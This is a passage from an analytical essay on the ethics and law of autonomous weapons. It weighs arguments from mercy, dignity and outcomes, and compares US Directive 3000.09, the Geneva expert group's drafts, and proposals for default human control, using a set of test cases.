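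Alex Leveringhaus's *Ethics and Autonomous Weapons* (2016) gives a central place to this freedom. He considers a soldier's ability always to choose not to pull the trigger a valuable part of human agency. Once a commander has launched an autonomous weapon, nobody can decide on his behalf not to fire. Heyns describes the same loss as the removal of a second barrier. In other attacks, force has to be legal, and a human being also has to think it warranted in that case. Sometimes that person concludes, in Heyns's phrase, "It's lawful, but it's awful", and holds fire.

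Walzer's collection also shows how fragile such mercy is. Robert Graves, sniping in the First World War, saw a German taking a bath. He didn't like the idea of shooting a naked man, so he handed the rifle to his sergeant, who killed the German. Soldiers have also used the freedom to do otherwise to murder prisoners and burn villages. Nobody knows whether they have used it more often to show mercy or to do worse.

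A commander could build some restraint into the weapon. He might choose a narrower target profile than the law requires, or have the weapon ignore one in ten lawful targets at random. Random sparing might save more lives than Orwell did by holding his fire, but few people would call it mercy. The argument rests on the value of a person's choice to spare someone, regardless of how many people survive.

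The mercy argument partly supports the distinction between people and objects, because soldiers usually spare an enemy after seeing something about him. Orwell, for example, chose not to shoot a man he saw running while holding up his trousers. A gunner firing at a closed tank cannot see its crew, so replacing the gunner with an autonomous weapon removes less opportunity for mercy than replacing a drone operator who can see the soldiers in a trench.

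But people inside machines sometimes receive mercy too, as in Heyns's own example. In December 1943 a German fighter pilot, Franz Stigler, caught up with a badly damaged American B-17 bomber. Shooting it down would have qualified him for a Knight's Cross. Instead he escorted it to safety so that other Germans would not fire on it. The bomber was military by nature, and an autonomous weapon restricted to such objects would have attacked it.

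### Whether the crew's deaths are a side effect

Supporters of the line can reply that an attacker who fires at a tank aims at the tank and merely foresees that the crew will die. The doctrine of double effect, which goes back to Thomas Aquinas, gives this distinction moral weight. In its usual form, an act with a good and a bad effect is permissible if it meets four conditions:

- The act is not wrong in itself.
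- The agent intends the good effect and only foresees the bad one.
- The bad effect is not the means to the good one.
- The good effect is important enough to justify the bad one.

A common test for the second and third conditions is whether the plan would still have worked if the harm had not occurred. A strike on a radar often passes, because if the munition wrecks the antenna while the operators are away, the attacker has still achieved everything he wanted.

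A tank is a harder case, because a slug that comes through the roof may stop it either by setting off its ammunition or by killing the people who drive it and fire its gun. In the second case, their deaths are the means of stopping the tank. Some harms are too close to what an agent intends for him to disown them, even if, like this attacker, he wanted only to put the tank out of action and would have been happy for the crew to survive. The philosopher Philippa Foot discussed explorers in a cave who blow up a man stuck in the only exit. It would be absurd for them to claim that they intended only to clear the exit and merely foresaw his death.

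The reply has a deeper problem, even where the deaths really are a side effect. Ethicists mainly use the doctrine of double effect to explain how an attacker may cause deaths that he may not intend, such as those of civilians near a target. Most accounts of war allow soldiers to kill enemy soldiers intentionally, so an attacker doesn't need the doctrine to justify killing the tank's crew. The complaint on the crew's behalf is that nobody considered them, acted for reasons concerning them or could have spared them. That complaint still holds if the target is described as the tank rather than the crew.

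If the moral objection did not cover side effects, an autonomous weapon that killed a family next to a tank would not offend against their dignity, because nobody aimed at them, but it would offend against the dignity of an enemy soldier it was set to target. Civilians would then have a weaker complaint than soldiers, which opponents of autonomous weapons would not want to accept.

Nagel's principle supports the distinction better, because it applies to what people do to each other intentionally. Someone who accepts it could consistently object to a weapon that targets soldiers but not to one that targets radars. But Sparrow extends the requirement of respect to people who die in an attack on somebody else, and it would be odd if a commander could avoid that requirement by choosing not to think about the radar's crew.

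Walzer thought the traditional doctrine was too lenient toward attackers. He argued that they must also try to reduce the harm they foresee to civilians, and accept some risk to themselves to do so. A pilot who flies lower to see better meets this requirement. A commander who launches an autonomous weapon can choose the place and time carefully, but can do nothing more to reduce the harm after launch.

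After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Germany passed a law that let the defence minister order the air force to shoot down a hijacked airliner. The Federal Constitutional Court struck it down in 2006, partly because shooting down the aircraft would violate the passengers' dignity. Heyns cites the ruling because the legislature had decided in advance, about a hypothetical case, that a certain category of people could be killed.

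The ruling supports the view that people keep their dignity even when the state targets the object they are in. However, the court found no violation of dignity in shooting down an aircraft that was empty or carried only the attackers. A tank's crew resemble the attackers more than the passengers, so a defender of strikes on tanks could cite this part of the ruling. But it would support the use of anti-personnel weapons just as much.

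### The case from outcomes

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, argues that autonomous weapons might one day obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. In Sparrow's summary of the case, a robot can take greater risks to confirm a target, carry better sensors and combine information faster. Sparrow, like Schmitt and Thurnher, adds that a robot feels no anger. Arkin compares machines with soldiers as they actually behave, citing a 2006 US Army survey in which only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines in Iraq agreed that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect.

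If he is right, a ban could cost lives. Asaro notes that some scholars consider a ban premature or even immoral. Sparrow objects that the comparison sets the wrong standard. An army can't excuse deliberately or negligently killing two civilians for every ten fighters by pointing out that other armies kill three. Soldiers have the power not to attack civilians, so Sparrow thinks it is reasonable to expect perfection, even though they seldom achieve it.

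This is right about deliberate and negligent killing, but Arkin's claim also covers honest mistakes. If an army tested a weapon thoroughly and found that it caused fewer mistaken killings than soldiers did, it would be odd to call the remaining ones negligent. At Sparrow's two rates, a campaign that killed 1,000 fighters would kill 200 civilians if it used the weapon and 300 if it used soldiers. Someone who would give up those hundred lives to preserve the dignity of enemy soldiers has to justify that choice to the hundred civilians who would die.

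Heyns responds to this challenge by arguing that the right to life protects a dignified life, not mere biological survival, so saving lives doesn't automatically outweigh dignity. That may be enough if protecting dignity would lead to only a few more deaths, but it is much less convincing if it would lead to many more, particularly since the people who would die aren't the ones whose dignity is protected.

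A variant of the outcomes argument appeals to consent. The historian Brian Williams has argued that people in Pakistan's tribal areas preferred American drone strikes to offensives by the Pakistani army, which were much more destructive. Civilians might likewise prefer accurate autonomous weapons to frightened soldiers. Sparrow replies that a choice between two threats is coerced and doesn't justify either. His reply shows that the civilians haven't waived any rights, but their preference is still evidence about which threat is worse.

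It is uncertain whether machines would do better. Arkin proposed an "ethical governor", software that would check each attack against the rules before allowing it. Sparrow answers that such software can only work with what the sensors have classified, and that applying the rules requires judgment about people's intentions and the wider battle. Arkin also suggested that a human could monitor the robot's reasoning and step in, but this would slow the weapon and expose it to jamming, as human supervision usually does. Others have proposed that the weapon refer doubtful cases to a human, but a machine that is poor at moral judgment will also be poor at detecting when its judgment is unreliable.

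Sparrow accepts that machines could distinguish lawful targets reliably in some settings, perhaps better than people. He lists attacks on ships, tanks, self-propelled artillery and aircraft in a limited area, and says few civilian targets exist in anti-submarine warfare. He thinks reliable discrimination in towns is still a long way off. Even in the favourable settings, a warship that has lost its guns and is struggling to stay afloat may give the same radar reading as one that can still fight.

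The targets in Sparrow's list of favourable settings are all objects, so a ban limited to weapons aimed at people would still allow the uses for which Arkin's claim is most plausible. The argument from outcomes fits the line between people and objects better than the arguments from dignity or reasons do, although it would group the fighters' pickup truck with the armed person in a town. This fit depends on today's technology, because the same argument would count against the ban if weapons became better than soldiers at recognising surrender and sparing civilians.

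The longer-term effects don't follow the line. Sparrow, Asaro and Heyns worry that wars will become more likely when fewer of one's own soldiers are at risk. An air force that could destroy an enemy's radars without endangering a pilot might start a war more readily, whether or not its weapons ever targeted a person. *Crimes of Dispassion* disputes the claim that autonomous weapons would be more humane. It argues that they make killing more routine for their users and make it easier for them to feel that someone else has authorised it, which weakens their moral restraint. These habits could also form in a unit that launches munitions at crewed vehicles every day.

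### Defence and hunting

A rival line would allow autonomous weapons to stop an attack under way but forbid them to search for targets. Rosert and Sauer come close to it. They say the concern is about autonomous targeting becoming more widespread and serving offensive purposes, not about existing systems such as the Patriot. They describe the Harpy as probably the best existing example of an autonomous weapon.

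The moral case for this line is that an immediate attack changes what the defender can reasonably do. If a missile is six seconds from a ship, nobody has time to reflect. A human attacker has also created the emergency, and his conduct shows that he is still fighting. Heyns writes that under human rights law, people should leave a decision to kill until the last possible moment, when nothing else will save a life. The law of war is more permissive, but he thinks it still treats killing as a response to an emergency. A machine that searches for a sleeping man is responding to an emergency only in the general sense that a war is under way.

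The table compares three possible rules for autonomous weapons. The first forbids using them to target people, the second forbids using them where the strike would kill people, and the third allows them only to stop an ongoing attack.

| Case | No targeting people | No killing people | Only stopping an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile approaching a ship | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Crewed bomber attacking the ship | Allowed | Prohibited | Allowed |
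| Empty drone parked on an airfield | Allowed | Allowed | Prohibited |
| Crewed radar found by a circling munition | Allowed | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| Soldier charging a position | Prohibited | Prohibited | Allowed |
| Soldier asleep in a trench | Prohibited | Prohibited | Prohibited |

The second rule fits the dignity, reasons and mercy arguments best, but it is the hardest for a navy to accept, because it would stop a ship's automatic guns from firing at a crewed bomber. It is also hard to apply, because a weapon that detects a vehicle such as a tank usually can't tell whether anyone is inside. In practice, the rule would limit autonomous weapons to targets that never carry people, such as missiles and small drones. Article 36 is less strict. It says that many of its objections to targeting people apply equally to weapons aimed at objects, but that such weapons may be "justifiable in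 limited circumstances", which nobody has yet defined.

The defensive rule has some appeal in the case of the bomber, but it also permits an automatic gun to fire at charging infantry. Horowitz's respondents might accept that because the gun protects their own side, but Asaro would not. The rule also has little support in existing law, because Additional Protocol I defines attacks as acts of violence "whether in offence or in defence" and applies the same restrictions to both.

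Limiting automatic fire to defence is also less safe than it sounds. In five of the six mistaken shootdowns described earlier, people or computers mistook a harmless aircraft for an attacker. A rule that permits automatic fire at whatever seems to be attacking does not correct that mistake, and a crew that believes it is about to die has little time to question what the computer shows.

It is also hard to say when an attack is under way. A tank reloading after a shot is presumably still attacking, but the case of a tank driving towards the front is less clear. An air-defence radar may be guiding a missile one moment and searching an empty sky the next. An invaded country could describe every strike on the invader's vehicles as defence. To be usable, the rule would need a limit in seconds or kilometres. A ship's crew could apply such a limit to an incoming missile far more easily than an army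 could in a land war.

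## How rules and draft rules have drawn the line

Since 2012, American policy has combined the defensive rule with the line between people and objects. Autonomous weapons that defend against an attack and target equipment are the easiest to get approved. But the policy only specifies who must approve a weapon, and it bans none. Diplomats in Geneva have tried to limit the targets themselves, but over fourteen months the limit in their draft became vaguer and then disappeared.

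### Directive 3000.09

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), usually known as Directive 3000.09, requires autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". An approval procedure largely determines what is appropriate. Two under secretaries and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve a weapon before formal development and again before troops receive it, and lawyers must review it at both stages. The three officials must be satisfied, among other things, that the weapon will finish an attack in the time its commander intends, or else stop or request instructions from an operator.

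Some weapons are exempt from this senior review and go through ordinary procurement. In the 2012 text, these included human-supervised autonomous weapons that defend a base or a crewed ship or vehicle against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle. The exemption did not cover "selecting humans as targets", so a Phalanx shooting down missiles qualified, but a sentry gun that picked out approaching infantry by itself did not, even if it defended the same base.

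The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) replaced that text and defines the exemption by the targets it allows, covering supervised defensive systems that "select and engage materiel targets". It also extends the exemption to weapons that defend drones and uncrewed vessels, and to weapons stationed away from the base they protect. The exemption still excludes weapons that target people.

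The two wordings could give different results in a few cases. If an attacker drove a civilian lorry full of explosives at the gate, the 2012 exemption would have covered an automatic gun that fired at the lorry, because the gun wouldn't be selecting a human. Under the 2023 wording, lawyers would have to decide whether a civilian lorry counts as materiel, which usually means the equipment and supplies of armed forces. Neither wording depends on whether anyone is inside the target, so a gun that fires automatically at a crewed bomber is presumably still exempt from the review.

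Of the six test cases, only the anti-ship missile clearly falls within the exemption. A munition that circles in search of radars is not intercepting an attack on a base or ship, so it needs the same approvals as one that searches for soldiers. Officials may well be stricter about the munition that searches for soldiers, but the directive sets no separate test for it.

With those signatures, the Pentagon can field a weapon that targets people. When the Pentagon released the 2023 text, Breaking Defense published an assessment that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". Michael Horowitz, the political scientist who ran the survey experiments on autonomous weapons, was by then a Pentagon official. He had told the same outlet the year before that the directive's basic approach remained sound. The 2012 version let the deputy secretary waive the senior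 review, but not the legal review, in cases of urgent military need.

The directive's precautions about targeting people apply only when a machine chooses the target. If an operator chooses a person and fires a missile that steers itself to him, the missile is "semi-autonomous" and needs no senior review. In 2012 the Pentagon added a rule that if such weapons on uncrewed aircraft and vehicles lose their communications link, they must not move on to targets that no operator has selected. Under that rule, a drone of the kind common in Ukraine could finish its attack on the chosen target after losing its link but could not look for another. The directive doesn't apply to mines.

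The 2023 text partly addresses the worry that a software update could turn a drone that recognises tanks into one that recognises people. If engineers change the intended targets so much that the weapon falls outside what officials approved, it must go back for senior review. The rule is sensible, but it applies only inside the Pentagon, and other governments can't check whether officials follow it.

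In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises the US Congress, still listed the directive's January 2023 text as the latest. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) then ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, dates the order to 5 June and notes that the directive had no fixed revision cycle before. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argued that the pending update should tighten definitions. The 90 days ran out on 3 September. No reliable report of a new version has followed, although the Pentagon could have issued one without publicity.

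Annual revision matters because other promises now depend on the directive. Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, quotes the alleged wording of OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon, under which OpenAI's system would not independently direct autonomous weapons wherever "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The directive calls for human judgment and senior approval, and a Pentagon lawyer could argue that neither is a requirement for human control. The next revision could change what the promise excludes without any change to the contract.

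### The Geneva drafts

In Geneva, the Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS) worked from a "rolling text". Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, proposed the text during the group's second session of 2024 and revised it during the talks. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists versions dated from November 2024 to September 2025. According to the ICRC, the 12 May 2025 version contained a clause restricting autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature.

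By 18 December the words "by nature" had gone. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) asked states to keep autonomous weapons within a defined perimeter and "restrict their use to military objects", to make harm to civilians less likely. The ICRC also cites this clause as a restriction to objects that are military by nature, but the wording only loosely supports that reading. "Military objects" is not the term Additional Protocol I uses, and it could mean any object that is a military objective, which would include the fighters' pickup truck and the hotel where troops are staying, or only military hardware, which would exclude both.

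Taken literally, the clause would also have excluded people, since a soldier isn't an object. The drafters probably didn't intend this. The clause's stated purpose was to protect civilians and civilian objects, and it would be strange for states to settle the most disputed question about autonomous weapons without mentioning soldiers.

In any case, the clause would not have bound anyone, because it was in a list of measures that states "should" take to keep weapons under human judgement and control. Another measure was to limit the types of target and the duration, area and number of strikes, but the draft did not name any type. It used the word "prohibited" only for other things, such as attacks on civilians, which are already unlawful, and the use of autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires.

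The group's work covers weapons aimed at objects as well as people, despite the word "lethal" in its name. The December draft covered any weapon that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator's intervention, even if an army can use it just to destroy equipment. It also covered weapons whose operators set the target's parameters beforehand, so a munition with a fixed library of radar signals fell within it.

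The July 2026 draft dropped the restriction on targets and, like the December draft, did not ban targeting people. The ICRC wrote in August that these omissions "significantly undermine the effectiveness" of the text. It proposed a paragraph 35 bis to ban anti-personnel autonomous weapons and a paragraph 36(b) bis, among the measures for keeping human control, to restore the restriction to military objectives by nature. It still called the July draft a strong and sufficient basis for negotiations. It wanted the limits in an eventual treaty but did not make them a condition for starting talks.

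The ICRC's August paper also gives a reason for the ban that has little to do with battlefields. Police forces might adopt weapons that recognise people, although human rights law allows them to use force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort. Criminals and armed groups might also obtain such weapons. The danger comes mostly from weapons that target people, because a munition that finds air-defence radars is of little use against a crowd. A ban under the CCW could only partly prevent this misuse, since the convention deals with armed conflict. But paragraph 35 bis would also prohibit states from developing the weapons, which would leave fewer of them to misuse.

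### What the expert group adopted

The expert group adopted its final report, including the 2026 elements, on Friday 4 September, after thirty days of formal meetings over three years. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), an AFP report, reported that 128 countries backed the agreement and that the text was not yet public.

In den Bosch presented the result to a preparatory meeting the following week. According to an automatic transcript of that meeting, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, he listed a definition of the weapons, the application of existing law with related prohibitions, a requirement of human judgement and control, measures to reduce risk, and rules on responsibility. He mentioned neither a restriction to objects that are military by nature nor a ban on targeting people.

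Both of the ICRC's proposals probably failed. Austria complained at the same meeting that the group had deleted important paragraphs, and that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute. Its disappointment would be hard to explain if the group had accepted either proposal, because that would have been a large gain for supporters of a treaty. But a summary can leave things out, so only the adopted wording could settle the matter.

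The definition in paragraph 25 affects how much any later limit on targets would achieve. Hours before the adoption, the chair read out the group's understanding of the definition, according to another United Nations transcript. A weapon counts if it can select and engage targets by itself, whatever its designers built it for. The group considered definitions based on a weapon's purpose or primary function and did not adopt them. This avoids the long dispute over what mine designers intended, although paragraph 35 bis would bring back the word "designed".

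The chair also explained that a "specific group of targets" is one that the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined themselves, such as a particular formation. If they choose only a category and the weapon selects which members to strike, the weapon still falls within the definition. This implies that a weapon sent against a specific group may fall outside the definition.

Suppose a commander has watched one platoon dig in and sends a weapon to kill its members. He could argue that he has chosen a specific group, so the weapon doesn't meet the definition and neither of the ICRC's proposals covers it. Yet the weapon would still have to find the men by their heat or outline, and it would strike a medic or a wounded man among them as readily as anyone else. The same argument would work for a tank company. A ban on targeting people would need to specify whether a commander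 has to identify each man or only his unit.

Turkey attached further reservations that evening. It said that "must" in the text reflects only each state's existing obligations, and that references to control don't require a human to direct a weapon constantly. It also opposed treating the group's work as a step towards a binding treaty. Since Turkey has not joined Additional Protocol I, it did not want the text to turn that treaty's rules into obligations for all states.

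### The states' arguments

At the preparatory meeting, Russia said it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions or prohibitions. It argued that existing law applies fully, that autonomous weapons can reduce harm, and that each state should decide for itself how to control them. Britain also wanted the work grounded in existing law, but welcomed the agreed text warmly and hoped to build on it. China asked for a next step that everyone could accept. Austria wanted negotiations on a protocol "to draw the line between the acceptable and the unacceptable", and said another round of discussion without that aim would solve nothing.

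None of these four states discussed types of target, and neither did Turkey in its reservations. Their reasons concern whether new law is needed at all, so their views on the target clause have to be inferred from that. A state that thinks existing law is enough would not welcome a restriction to objects military by nature, because it goes further than existing law. The restriction would forbid a strike on a truck full of fighters even where the commander had good grounds to expect no civilian vehicles.

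The United States took the same general approach in 2023, when it proposed draft articles with Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan, Poland and South Korea. The articles set out prohibitions that follow from the existing law of war, for example on autonomous weapons designed to attack civilians. They do not ban weapons by type of target, so they would allow a weapon for use against infantry as long as an army could use it within the ordinary rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions.

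By March 2026 the United States was resisting even the phrase "human control". Varella reports that the US delegation proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead, and that many other delegations rejected this as too weak. She writes for the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, which campaigns for a treaty. Some delegations objected that "control" is not a term in existing law. Pakistan answered that the safeguards should be judged by whether they meet the challenges of this century, whether or not the law had used the words before.

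Pakistan has the stronger argument. The law of attack already forbids the unlawful strikes, but it leaves every commander to decide whether a profile is good enough for a given road or trench. In Kaplow's terms, the seven states would keep a standard, and the ICRC would add rules to it. A state can reasonably think that these particular rules forbid too much, but saying that they are new does not show this. The state would have to describe useful and lawful strikes that the rules would prevent.

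Support for negotiations grew quickly. Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on Autonomous Weapons Digs into Details* (2025) counted 42 states in September 2025 that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text, and Varella counted more than 70 by the end of the March session. Their willingness to start from a draft that mentioned "military objects" doesn't show that they cared about the phrase.

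The clause's removal also does not show that most states opposed it. The group worked by consensus, so a few delegations could get a clause removed even if a large majority wanted to keep it. Belgium warned in March that the group might delete paragraph after paragraph in a "consensus spree". A text that everyone accepts is useful as a minimum standard, but it is poor evidence of where most governments would draw the line.

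The Review Conference, which the CCW's members hold every five years, was due to decide what came next. Human Rights Watch (2026), together with Amnesty International and the coalition Stop Killer Robots, asked it for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate others. The conference met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026 and agreed to work on an instrument until 2028, without deciding whether it would be legally binding.

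This gives the ICRC and its supporters time to bring back a limit on targets, but whether that limit would be legally binding is still undecided. Governments that refuse a treaty clause on targets might accept the same words in a political declaration, which they could abandon in the next war. States that want a binding rule would then have to choose between a strong clause in a non-binding declaration and a weaker one in a treaty.

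### Human control by default

In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (2021), international lawyer Daniele Amoroso and philosopher of science Guglielmo Tamburrini start from the amount of human control instead of the type of target. They propose that strict human control apply to every weapon unless states have agreed on an exception.

Amoroso and Tamburrini use a five-level scale of human control by the roboticist Noel Sharkey. At the first and strictest level, a person selects the target and starts the attack. At the second, a program suggests targets and a person chooses among them. At the third, the program selects a target but needs a person's approval to attack. At the fourth, it selects a target and attacks unless a person vetoes the strike in time. At the fifth, it selects and attacks targets without human involvement. Amoroso and Tamburrini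 would make the strictest levels the default, because nobody can predict well enough how autonomous weapons will behave in war.

On this account, a person in control of a weapon has three jobs. He must be able to catch the weapon's mistakes before they cause an unlawful attack. He must be involved closely enough for a court to hold him responsible. And he must make the decisions that affect people's lives, physical integrity and property, because only a moral agent should make them. States could accept less control for a particular use only if they agreed internationally that people could still do all three jobs.

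Defensive systems that aim at materiel are the main candidates for an exception. When a ship's gun fires at incoming missiles, an officer's veto may be the only feasible human control. The proposal resembles the exemption in Directive 3000.09, which also favours supervised defence against materiel. But the directive also lets three senior officials approve a weapon that searches for soldiers or tanks by itself. The default rule would require an international agreement for any exception, so no government could approve such a weapon alone.

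This handles the crewed radar and the pickup truck better than either of the ICRC's limits. A person would have to look at each radar before the strike, and might notice the clinic beside it. A person would also have to decide about each truck, whatever the drafters meant by "represents" or "by nature", so it would matter little whether an army described its target as a rifle or as the man holding it.

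The rule would restrict weapons that armies already use. A Harpy searching for radars on its own and a SMArt 155 shell would both need exceptions. Operators would have to keep a link to most weapons, and the enemy would try to jam it. If the CCW's members had to agree on each exception by consensus, a single state could hold one up for years. States might accept that delay for new weapons, but those that own the Harpy would be unlikely to sign a treaty that grounded it in the meantime.

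Human control also has to be effective. The Patriot's crew approved the shot that destroyed the Tornado, and the officers who reviewed Lavender's results said they sometimes spent twenty seconds on a name. Amoroso and Tamburrini can answer that neither case meets their first requirement, since the people involved were in no position to catch the mistake. This answer is fair, but it makes their rule harder to verify, because an inspector can establish that a weapon won't fire until someone presses a button, but not that the person had the time and information to refuse.

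The table shows how the default rule, the ICRC's two limits and existing law apply to the six test cases. "Military by nature" here covers only objects, as the ICRC intends, although Dinstein would also include soldiers. Existing law would still apply under all the other rules, so "allowed" in their columns means only that the additional rule doesn't forbid the attack.

| Test case | Existing law | By-nature limit | Anti-personnel ban | Control by default |
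|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile heading for a warship | Lawful | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed as an agreed exception, with a person able to stop it |
| Crewed radar | Lawful unless the expected civilian harm is excessive | Allowed | Allowed | A person must choose the target |
| Tank | Lawful where buses and ambulances are unlikely to match and civilian harm is not excessive | Allowed | Allowed | A person must choose the target |
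| Fighters' pickup truck | Lawful only where the user can rule out a return to civilian use | Prohibited | Allowed, unless the profile "represents" the people in it | A person must choose the target |
| Soldier in a trench | Lawful in principle, but not where the weapon is likely to strike the wounded or surrendering | Prohibited | Prohibited | A person must choose the target |
| Armed person in a town | Almost never lawful | Prohibited | Prohibited | A person must choose the target |
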